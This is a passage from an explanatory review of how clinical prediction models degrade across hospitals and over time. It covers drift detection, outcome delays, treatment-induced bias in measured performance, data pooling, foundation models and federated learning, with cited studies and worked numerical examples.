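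The one-way transfer between hospital types is harder to explain. When the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. This area summarises the share of alarms that are correct at each level of sensitivity, so the model could rank younger patients better overall and still raise more false alarms.

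Subasri and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the larger number of nursing home patients in community hospitals, or differences between city and suburb. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the academic hospitals supplied more than twice as many admissions. Their training data would have included more patients of every kind, with many like those in community hospitals.

The changes in blood testing reduced performance most in certain groups of patients. After the change in D-dimer testing, the AUROC fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.11 for those with cancer. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. These results come from one hospital and some of the groups must have been small, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they show that a change in how often doctors order a test can reduce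 a model's performance even if the test itself stays the same.

### Training across the seven hospitals

The researchers also tested whether training on several hospitals' records would make the model more reliable. Training on all seven raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training only on community hospitals' records did about as well for those hospitals, with a gain of 0.05, although community hospitals had far fewer patients.

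Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on records from the place where it will be used, helped at six of the seven hospitals. The researchers adjusted only the last layer of the neural network. But as they fine-tuned it on more records from community hospitals, the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals. At the seventh hospital, leaving another hospital's records out of the training data worked best. Those two hospitals differed most in their share of patients from one diagnostic group, mainly people receiving palliative care, for whom the model worked worst.

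### Updating when the detector raises an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also simulated the model's use from March 2019 to August 2020, updating it whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used a p-value threshold of 0.01, tested 1,000 admissions at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of records. Training for too long on recent patients caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses patterns it had learned from earlier data.

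The article reports that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. This figure is very hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Yet the study reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model across the main groups of diagnoses, and the detector found no shift over the Covid-19 period as a whole. The 0.44 may be a misprint. It is reasonable to conclude that updating helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

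Even the smaller claim needs some caution, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months in which they measured the benefit. This tends to make a method look better than it would on new data. A hospital can also detect a shift without knowing outcomes, but it needs them to retrain the model. If an alarm goes off in the first week of an epidemic, the hospital still has to wait to learn which patients died.

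### Why a detected shift may be harmless

Suppose a ward starts admitting more people in their twenties. They are less likely to die than older patients, so a good model will give them lower risks. The detector will raise an alarm because the predictions have fallen, even though the model is working correctly. The shift that the Toronto researchers detected in younger patients could partly reflect a change like this.

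Monitoring can also make the opposite mistake and miss a harmful change. The more sensitive troponin test in Toronto triggered no alarm, although such upgrades are a standard example of a change that can mislead a model. Perhaps this model relied little on troponin. But the absence of an alarm shows only that the predictions looked similar to earlier ones. Checking whether they were still right requires comparing them with patient outcomes.

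A small technical change can be very harmful. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened, describes an AI system for breast screening. After a software update to the mammography machines altered the images, the system recalled three times as many women for further tests. The AI model had not changed, and the remedy was to set new thresholds for the new software.

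A shift can matter to a hospital even when every prediction is still accurate. If more high-risk patients arrive, more will cross the threshold for treatment, and the hospital will need more staff or beds. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore recommend judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and likely effect on patients, and deciding in advance how large a change should trigger action. They suggest checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether staff now record the outcome differently. Several causes often act together, and according to the review, working out how much each one contributes to a decline is an open problem.

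Software can help with some of these checks. The free tool presented in *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data from different months or hospitals differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains a simple model on each batch of data and tests it on the others to show whether the differences affect accuracy. This second step needs outcomes. The right remedy also depends on the type of shift, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues) proposes a way to identify the type in medical images without outcomes.

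Another approach is to check individual cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that indicates whether a radiologist should have more or less confidence in an AI system's reading of a scan. The radiologist can then recheck a doubtful case straight away. But every unnecessary warning takes time, and too many could make radiologists trust the AI system less even when it is right.

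### Waiting for the outcomes

The time it takes to learn the outcome depends on what the model predicts. For Kopanitsa's four systems, the typical delays were:

| System | Outcome | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Diagnosis of sepsis | 3 to 14 days |
| C | Confirmed diagnosis in a specialist clinic | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7 to 30 days |

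A transfer appears in the hospital's records almost immediately, but a diagnosis may depend on further tests, a specialist's opinion or the codes that staff enter after the patient has gone home.

The hospital then has to collect enough outcomes to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% and the true rate rises to 6%. By a standard calculation, a hospital needs about 3,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it uses the model on 300 patients a month, reaching that number takes 13 months, plus the wait for the last patients' outcomes. A large hospital network could reach it in weeks.

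Kopanitsa proposes using missing and late data as an early warning and outcomes to confirm it later. A hospital could then investigate sooner, but it would still have to decide whether to keep using the model before knowing whether the predictions had become less accurate.

### How a useful alarm can make a model look wrong

Outcomes can also be misleading once they are known. If a model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the record shows an alarm followed by no deterioration, which an analyst would normally count as a false alarm.

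Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on a model's predictions affects its measured performance. They used a published model with an original AUROC of 0.86, and assumed that doctors treated some flagged patients who had not been treated before and that treatment sometimes prevented the bad outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell to as low as 0.24, although the predictions had not changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model appears to rank patients backwards, which happens here because treatment prevented the bad outcome in the patients it had placed at highest risk.

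A smaller example shows the effect on alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent 30 of the 40 cases:

| | Without the extra treatment | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
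| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40 / 60 = 67% | 10 / 30 = 33% |

A hospital that took the right-hand column at face value might switch off a model that had just prevented 30 emergencies. Retraining on these records could be worse, because the new model would learn that patients like the 30 whose emergencies were prevented are at low risk.

The cleanest way to measure the model's accuracy would be to hide its alarms for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. But once doctors rely on the alarms, hiding them could endanger those patients. Hospitals can also monitor how many patients deteriorate overall, but that number also depends on the season, other changes in care and whether doctors pay attention to the alarms. Adding treatment as a model input can make the problem worse, because the treated patients in past records were often the sickest. The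 model may therefore learn that treatment is a sign of higher risk, when in fact it lowers the risk.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the recorded figures. For positive predictive value, the formula is

corrected PPV = recorded PPV − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model cut the overall deterioration rate from 6% to 3%, an effect of −0.03, and flagged 10% of patients. The corrected value is 0.10 + (0.03 / 0.10) = 0.40, which is the true value.

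A real hospital would not know the −0.03, because it cannot observe what would have happened without the model. It can estimate this effect from the treatment instead:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share treated after installation) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points on average, and the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 15%. The effect of the model is then (−0.30 × 0.15) − (−0.30 × 0.05) = −0.03, a drop of 3 percentage points in average risk. The formula also allows the effect of treatment to differ between the two periods.

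In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. But the researchers knew the effect of treatment in their simulated patients, whereas a hospital has to estimate it from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. In the example, an error of 10 percentage points in the estimated effect would make the corrected positive predictive value wrong by 10 points. The error in the corrected value would be much smaller if the number of treatments could not increase, as when an intensive care unit is always full and the model affects only who gets a bed.

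This problem could also affect Kopanitsa's results, since staff saw the predictions of all four systems and the study did not model how they responded. For system A, the bias could go in either direction. Staff might respond to an alarm by treating the patient successfully on the ward, which would make the model look wrong, or by arranging the transfer it predicted, which would make it look right. The transfer rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so alarms probably did not prevent many transfers. The correction could not settle the question in its present form, because it assumes one prediction per patient and system A made about twelve.

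## Would a larger pooled dataset solve the problem?

Pooling records from many hospitals usually makes a model more accurate at a hospital that supplied none of them. But a model trained on enough of that hospital's own records tends to do at least as well there, and adding a hospital to the pool sometimes makes a model worse.

Pooling can help a model learn about rare kinds of patients, because a kind seen only a few times at each of ten hospitals may appear often enough across all ten. It also makes local habits less useful to the training algorithm. If one hospital orders a blood test only for patients who look very ill, an algorithm trained on its data can use the order itself as a sign of severe illness. But if nine other hospitals in the pool order the test for nearly everyone, the algorithm has to learn from the result instead. Small hospitals have another reason to want a shared model.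 As Dam and colleagues point out, they may not have enough patients to train a good one alone.

### Tests on intensive care records

*The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024) tested pooling on 334,812 intensive care stays. The records came from four public collections, which cover one hospital in Amsterdam, one in Switzerland, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, and the many American hospitals in eICU. The researchers trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, and kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours. They tested each network on every collection, including those it had not been trained on.

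Their preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), gives the full results. Averaged over the four test collections, the AUROCs for one type of network were:

| Training data | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test collection's own records | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One other collection, on average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| The best other collection | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
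| The other three, pooled | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| All four, pooled | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Networks trained on three pooled outside collections scored, on average, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than networks trained on only one of them. The best single collection did about as well as the pool, but a hospital with no outcome data of its own cannot tell which collection that will be. Part of the benefit of pooling is therefore that the hospital avoids choosing a poor one. The pooled networks still scored 0.03 to 0.07 lower than networks trained on the test collection's own records.

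Adding outside records to a hospital's own helped only with sepsis, and it helped most where sepsis cases were scarce. AUROC rose by 0.055 in Amsterdam, which had 764 cases, but by only 0.003 in eICU, which had 5,835. The Swiss hospital and MIMIC-IV fell between these two in both number of cases and size of gain.

Predicting kidney injury at the Swiss hospital shows a limit of pooling. A network trained on the hospital's own data scored 0.83, while networks trained on each of the other three collections scored no higher than 0.71, and one trained on those three pooled together scored 0.68. The definition of kidney injury depends partly on how much urine a patient produces. The Swiss records gave this as a rate, but the researchers had to calculate the rate from volumes in the other collections. The same definition may therefore have picked out different patients, which would be concept shift.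 More records from the other three sources would not correct that.

Training on more hospitals did not always improve performance. On the two European hospitals, networks trained on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single hospital, scored higher in five of six comparisons than networks trained on eICU, which has more than twice as many stays from about 200 hospitals. Most of the differences were small, but they fit the conclusion of Rockenschaub and colleagues that good performance at a new hospital still depends on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

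Networks trained on pooled data also tended to overestimate risk at the new site, so a hospital would need to recalibrate them even when they ranked patients well.

The researchers tried five training methods designed to make better use of data from several hospitals, and none was consistently better than simply pooling it. One, variance risk extrapolation, penalises a network when its error differs between training hospitals. It raised the AUROC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.68 to 0.75. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.66 in eICU and from 0.84 to 0.75 in MIMIC-IV, and a hospital could not have known beforehand which effect it would get.

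### How many local patients a pool is worth

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) asked how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as one trained only on other hospitals' data. Using nine intensive care databases covering about 400,000 patients, they predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure and the blood levels of two substances.

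For five of the databases, the outside records were about as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Once a hospital had somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own, the outside records added nothing. In between, training on outside records and then adjusting the model with local ones worked best.

Collecting data from 10,000 patients can take years. The Amsterdam database contains about 20,000 patients from 14 years, an average of roughly 10,000 every seven years. After that long, the oldest records may no longer reflect current patients or practice.

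For a Chinese children's hospital, outside records helped only about as much as records from 100 local patients in the two tasks that predicted blood levels. The outside records came almost entirely from adults. A large pool does little for a hospital if it includes few patients like the ones that hospital treats.

Londschien and colleagues also tried to improve on simple pooling. Their method, anchor regression, favours relationships that hold at every hospital. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, for example, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on how readily local doctors prescribe them. In its simplest form, the method minimises

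Σ over hospitals [ Σ over patients (y − ŷ)² + (γ − 1) × n × ē² ]

Here ŷ is the prediction, n is the number of observations from a hospital, and ē is the model's average error there. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary pooling. A higher γ penalises a model whose predictions are systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel out across the pool.

When the researchers predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a version of the method built on decision trees reduced the error by about 1% for four databases and 3% for the children's hospital. The gains were small, but for some databases a hospital would have needed about twice as many local patients to match them. γ is difficult to choose without data from the new hospital. The usual procedure, which holds out each training database in turn, gave values that were too low for the most unusual hospitals.

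Other studies also found that outside data matter most when local data are scarce. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and found outside models or data useful only when a hospital had little or no data of its own. Simple models also transferred between the two hospitals more reliably than complex ones, which often learned local patterns. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), training on pooled records before local training helped mainly when there were fewer than 5,000 local examples.

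### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues found that adding data from a second hospital often reduced a model's accuracy for the patients it already served worst. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, California, Maryland and Spain, about 650,000 images in total. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained a network on one collection and then on that collection plus another.

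The researchers divided the test X-rays into four groups, those with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second collection lowered it in 47 of 108 settings (43%). This was a favourable test for pooling, because the added X-rays came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When they kept the total number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

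A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others at both hospitals. Pneumonia is common at A and rare at B:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 300 | 20 |
| With pneumonia and the shadow | 240 | 16 |
| Without pneumonia but with the shadow | 140 | 196 |
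| Risk of pneumonia for a patient with the shadow | 240 / 380 = 63% | 16 / 212 = 8% |

A model that uses only the shadow gives everyone who has it a risk of 256 / 592 = 43%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the model flags them all, and its accuracy is 80% in each of the four groups.

Now suppose the model can also recognise the hospital from the image. It gives patients with the shadow a risk of 63% at A and 8% at B, so it flags only those at A. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, because the model avoids 196 false alarms at B. The AUROC for the mixed X-rays also rises, from 0.80 to 0.89. But the model now misses all 20 patients with pneumonia at B, and worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to zero. Within each hospital, the AUROC is still 0.80, so the model is no better at finding pneumonia than before.

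In this example, 8% is the correct risk at B. The harm there comes from using one threshold at both hospitals, and B could avoid much of it by choosing a lower threshold. The more serious problem would arise at a third hospital with the same X-ray machines as B but as much pneumonia as A. The model would give patients there who have the shadow a risk of 8%, when their true risk is 63%.

Compton and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for X-rays that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the rest. A network could identify which of four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, even when given only an 8×8-pixel patch from the centre of the image.

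Adding a hospital's data almost always helped with an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, so a network may gain more from using the hospital to guess the diagnosis. For most diseases, adding data hurt most when the disease was much rarer in the added collection than in the original.

Worst-group accuracy is a severe measure. Its median for pneumonia was only 16%, so the typical model classified at least one group very badly. The measure also depends on the threshold, so setting a separate threshold for each hospital might recover some of the losses. The study tested each network on only two hospitals, at least one of which had supplied its training data, so it does not show how pooling affects accuracy at a third. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks scored highest in Indiana when trained on both of the other sites, despite the shortcut.

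### When balancing helps

Balancing removes some of the excess X-rays so that the disease is equally common in both hospitals' data. In the example, a developer would keep all 20 of B's patients with pneumonia but only 47 of the 980 without it. Pneumonia would then affect 30% of the patients from each hospital. A patient with the shadow would have a 63% risk of pneumonia at either hospital, so recognising the hospital would no longer help the model.

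This means discarding 933 X-rays, nearly half of the total. It also makes the model overestimate risk at B, where the true risk for a patient with the shadow is still 8%, so B has to recalibrate the model. The developer could instead keep the excess X-rays and give them less weight, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

Balancing gave better worst-group accuracy than unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm. But it beat using a single hospital's data in only 33 of the 47, and in the other 14, leaving the second hospital out would have been better. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it removed useful images.

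Balancing helped most when the disease rates differed widely. It makes a disease equally common in the data from each hospital, but the disease can still look different from one hospital to another. If patients at A arrive late in their illness, with large shadows, and patients at B arrive early, with faint ones, a faint shadow is a stronger sign of pneumonia at B than at A. A model could therefore still gain from recognising the hospital in a balanced dataset.

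### Choosing which hospitals to add

If data from some hospitals help a model and data from others hurt it, a developer needs a way to choose between them. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for one in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 of the hospitals in eICU. They trained models on 1,500 patients from one hospital to predict death in intensive care, then added 1,500 patients from another. Adding the same hospital's records raised the AUROC by 0.08 when the original patients came from one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 when they came from another.

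Pooling gives a developer more patients, but the added patients are less like those at the target hospital. This trade-off can get worse as the pool grows, because a developer who starts with the most similar hospitals eventually has only dissimilar ones left to add.

To measure similarity, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. They then averaged the probability it gave that records from the candidate hospital really came from there. An average near 0.5 means the two sets of records look alike, and an average near 1 means the classifier can easily separate them. For the hospital numbered 199 in the database, the results were:

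| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture from all the others | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small, and each test used only 400 patients. At most of the hospitals 5% to 10% of patients died, or about 20 to 40 per test, so chance could account for much of the variation. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between the similarity score and the change in AUROC was −0.30, so the score explains only about 9% of the variation between pairs. The score still has some use, whereas differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates, which a developer might check first, showed no significant correlation with the loss of accuracy.

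The best choice of hospitals to add also depends on the model. For one hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals, perhaps because neural networks benefit more from extra data. Better overall performance can also hide worse results for some patients. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC but lowered accuracy in the worst-served demographic group from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same strategy raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. The groups were probably too small for either figure to be reliable.

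Results from Toronto also support pooling records from similar hospitals rather than building a larger pool. Community hospitals there gained as much from one another's records as from the records of all seven hospitals.

### Models trained on millions of records

All of these pools are small compared with the largest collections of health records. Epic's Curiosity models, originally called Comet, were trained on records from 118 million patients at 310 health systems. Like England's Foresight model, they predict the next event in a patient's record. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) explains that a Curiosity model estimates a risk by generating many possible futures for the patient. If 12 of 100 futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 12%.

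The larger versions predicted better, and the models generally matched or beat those built for a single task. But the training and test data both came from Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records, which hospitals contribute to through Epic's software. The results therefore do not show how well the models would work with another vendor's records or in another country.

For many American hospitals, this may not matter much. Cosmos now holds more than 300 million patient records, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). A hospital that contributes to Cosmos and uses a model trained on it would have a model trained partly on its own patients. Pooling did best in that situation, which is the last row of the table from Rockenschaub and colleagues. A very large pool can reduce distribution shift by including most of the places where hospitals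 will use the model.

Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, then applied it unchanged to 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it was only slightly less accurate. This is encouraging, especially because UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British population as a whole. But Britain and Denmark are both wealthy northern European countries with public health systems, and they code diagnoses in similar ways. A test in India or Nigeria would be better evidence of how well the model works in different settings. Foresight would have trained on a far more complete population than UK Biobank's, but NHS England paused it before any results came out.

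Burger and colleagues trained a general model on 650,000 intensive care stays from the United States, Europe and China. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that the model works at hospitals outside the training data and outperforms conventional models. But according to Londschien and colleagues, quadrupling the outside data improved the model only about as much as doubling the local data. If data from 100,000 outside patients helped as much as data from 5,000 local ones, it would take about 400,000 outside patients to match 10,000 local ones and 1.6 million to match 20,000. Londschien and colleagues also report that the large model's performance at new hospitals was equivalent to having data from several thousand local patients, about the same as they had found with far simpler models.

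More records also help less when the outcome depends on local decisions. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) took a model trained on Boston patients from before the pandemic and tested it on Chicago patients treated during the pandemic. Accuracy fell substantially, particularly for predicting intensive care admission and ventilator use. Both depend on hospital policy and on how many beds are free, which a patient's record may not show. Further training on Chicago records substantially improved the model.

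*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* found the same problem in children's care. Models trained on data from many institutions to predict whether a child would need intensive care did much worse at a single hospital than in earlier tests. Models built at that hospital with the same method and inputs did very well. The evaluation suggests that the cause was the outcome being predicted, because where a child receives care depends on beds, nurses and local rules. A model trained on data from every hospital in the country would still learn the average admission policy, which may differ from the policy of the hospital using it.

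A large model can still give a hospital a better starting point. For example, *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) reports improvements on three outside intensive care datasets after only a little further training on each.

### Language models and real patients

General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn largely from websites, books and journal articles. Few hospital records are public, so the main mismatch is between published text and the notes and patients the model is used on. Exam questions resemble published text. Their writers have already picked out the relevant facts, left out most of the others and made sure there is one best answer. A real record may contain years of notes, with local abbreviations, copied paragraphs and contradictions, and the decisive test may not have been done yet.

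In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, Hager and colleagues tested how well several open language models could diagnose 2,400 patients from the MIMIC records, each with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models were less accurate than doctors, and they did worse when they had to choose which tests to request than when they received all the results at once.

Patients' own descriptions cause similar problems. In February 2026, Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through written medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in barely a third of cases, no better than a control group using whatever other sources they liked. Some participants left out important details, so the model received less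 information than an exam question would supply. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026) also describes mixed results for a health chatbot in diagnosing problems.

Language models can nevertheless help in places unlike those that produced most of their training text. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, a language model checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians still examined the patients and wrote the notes, so the model did not have to gather the information.

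These three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date. Exam scores have also become harder to interpret, because a model's training text may include the published questions and answers, and a high score would then partly reflect memorization. A hospital's private notes are much less likely to be in the training text, which makes them a better test.

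## Can hospitals train a model together without pooling records?

Hospitals can train a shared model through federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its own records and exchanges copies of the model with a central server. The shared model often ranks patients almost as well as one trained on pooled records. But most published projects are simulations, and very few have produced a model that doctors use.

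### How federated averaging works

The standard method is federated averaging. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, applied it to 21 Brazilian hospitals. It works like this:

1. A server sets starting values for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and sends the model to every hospital.
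2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, usually for a few passes through the data.
3. Each hospital returns its adjusted parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the average back.
5. The hospitals and server repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model stops improving, which can take anywhere from ten rounds to more than a hundred.

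In symbols, the average is

w = Σ over hospitals k of (n_k / n) × w_k

where w_k is the value that hospital k returns, n_k is its number of patients and n is the total.

Suppose three hospitals with 10,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients return 0.50, 0.80 and 1.20 for one parameter. The average is

(10,000 × 0.50 + 3,000 × 0.80 + 1,000 × 1.20) / 14,000 = 0.61

The shared model's parameter is 0.11 away from the largest hospital's value but 0.59 away from the smallest's. If the parameter is the weight that a logistic regression gives to a raised blood marker, the smallest hospital's own model multiplies the odds of death by 3.3 when the marker is raised, while the shared model multiplies them by only 1.8. For a patient there with a raised marker whose risk would otherwise be 20%, the hospital's own model predicts a 45% risk and the shared model predicts 32%.

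Which prediction is better depends on why the smallest hospital's value differs, and the three numbers alone are not enough to tell why. A thousand patients may include few deaths, so 1.20 could be partly chance, in which case averaging would help. But if the hospital uses a different test or treats different patients, averaging would hide a real difference.

Federated averaging can match pooled training exactly in one special case. If each hospital takes a single training step of size η on all its patients, it returns w_k = w − η∇F_k(w), where F_k is the model's average error on its patients and ∇F_k is the slope of that error. The weighted average is then

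w − η × Σ (n_k / n) ∇F_k(w)

which is the step that the same algorithm would take on the pooled records. Even in this ideal case, the model can learn to recognise hospitals or mix up incompatible definitions, just as a pooled model can. In practice, hospitals take many steps between exchanges to reduce communication. Each copy drifts towards whatever suits its own patients, and the average of these copies may work worse than a pooled model.

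### Corrections for hospitals that differ

A method called FedProx limits the drift. Each hospital minimises

F_k(w) + (μ / 2) × ‖w − w_t‖²

where w_t is the latest shared model. The second term penalises a copy for moving away from that model, and a higher μ makes the penalty stronger. FedProx makes training more stable but still gives every hospital the same model.

After the last exchange, each hospital can fine-tune the shared model on its own records to get its own final version. In the example, if each fine-tuning step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1.20, three steps move the smallest hospital's parameter from 0.61 to 0.90. Stopping there keeps some of the other hospitals' influence, which is useful if 1.20 is partly due to chance.

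Other methods change how much each hospital's copy of the model counts in the average. FedMAP, for example, weights each copy by how well it fits its hospital's data and how close it stays to what the hospitals have learned together, instead of by patient numbers alone.

Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, compared these approaches on a live network linking Amsterdam University Medical Center with NHS Blood and Transplant, England's blood service. The model predicts iron deficiency from a routine blood count. The AUROCs were:

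| Training method | Amsterdam hospital patients | English blood donors |
|---|---|---|
| Own records only | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Federated averaging | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 |

Ordinary averaging gave both institutions a worse model than they could have trained alone. About 1.4 times as many training samples came from Amsterdam as from the donors, but only 2.8% of the Amsterdam samples showed iron deficiency, compared with 19.5% of the donors' samples. FedMAP did better than local training at both institutions, though all the differences are small and the study did not formally test them. The study's confidence interval for FedMAP in Amsterdam is nearly twenty times narrower than the one for local training on the same test patients, so the two intervals probably don't measure the same kind of uncertainty.

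The outcome label also meant different things at the two institutions. Both counted a person as iron-deficient if ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was below 15 micrograms per litre. But inflammation raises ferritin regardless of iron stores, and it was much more common among the Amsterdam hospital patients, so the threshold misses more iron deficiency there than among the donors. A different averaging method cannot correct this mismatch.

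### Two early international studies

The EXAM project showed in 2021 that hospitals on several continents could train a model without pooling records. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes how 20 institutions used 16,148 cases to predict how much oxygen a patient arriving at an emergency department would need. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and federated learning software, organised the study.

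For predictions 24 hours ahead, models trained at a single site had an average AUROC of 0.795 on that site's patients and 0.667 across all the sites' patients. The federated model scored 0.920. It also averaged 0.944 at three hospitals that had not taken part in training, but all three were in Massachusetts, as were several training sites. Some of the local models were very weak because they had few severe cases to learn from, and one site's test set contained only two. The study shows that training together helped, but it did not include a model trained on pooled records, so it cannot show whether keeping records apart led to any loss in performance.

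A larger project trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and usually fatal brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Of those sites, 49 trained the model over the network, 16 had supplied scans to an existing public collection, and 6 supplied only test data.

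The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlines' volumes. For the tumour core, the part surgeons aim to remove, the final model scored 27% higher at the six test sites than a model trained only on 231 public cases. Here too, the comparison was with a model that had far less data, not with a pooled model. An intermediate version involving 2,471 cases did about as well as the final one.

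The project also showed that mistakes are harder to find when nobody can look at all the data. One site had outlined some tumours wrongly, and the organisers discovered this only after training. The site had just 46 cases, so the errors probably did little damage to the shared model.

Rare diseases are probably the best use for federated learning, because no single hospital has enough patients to train a model. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which covers anal cancer, points out that genetic profiling is also dividing common cancers into many rarer ones, so this problem will affect more patients.

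### How federated models compare with pooled ones

The broadest comparison is *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 studies published up to March 2024. Most of the decentralized models were federated, and the rest used related methods that also leave records in place. Pooled training gave a higher AUROC in 51% of comparisons, but higher accuracy in 78%. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, so a hospital that relies on a federated model's ranking may still need to set its own threshold. The 8,149 comparisons are far from independent, since they average about 50 per study.

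The decentralised models were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, argue that single-site models are the right baseline because hospitals often have no lawful or contractual way to pool records. That argument is good for small hospitals but weaker for large ones with plenty of their own data.

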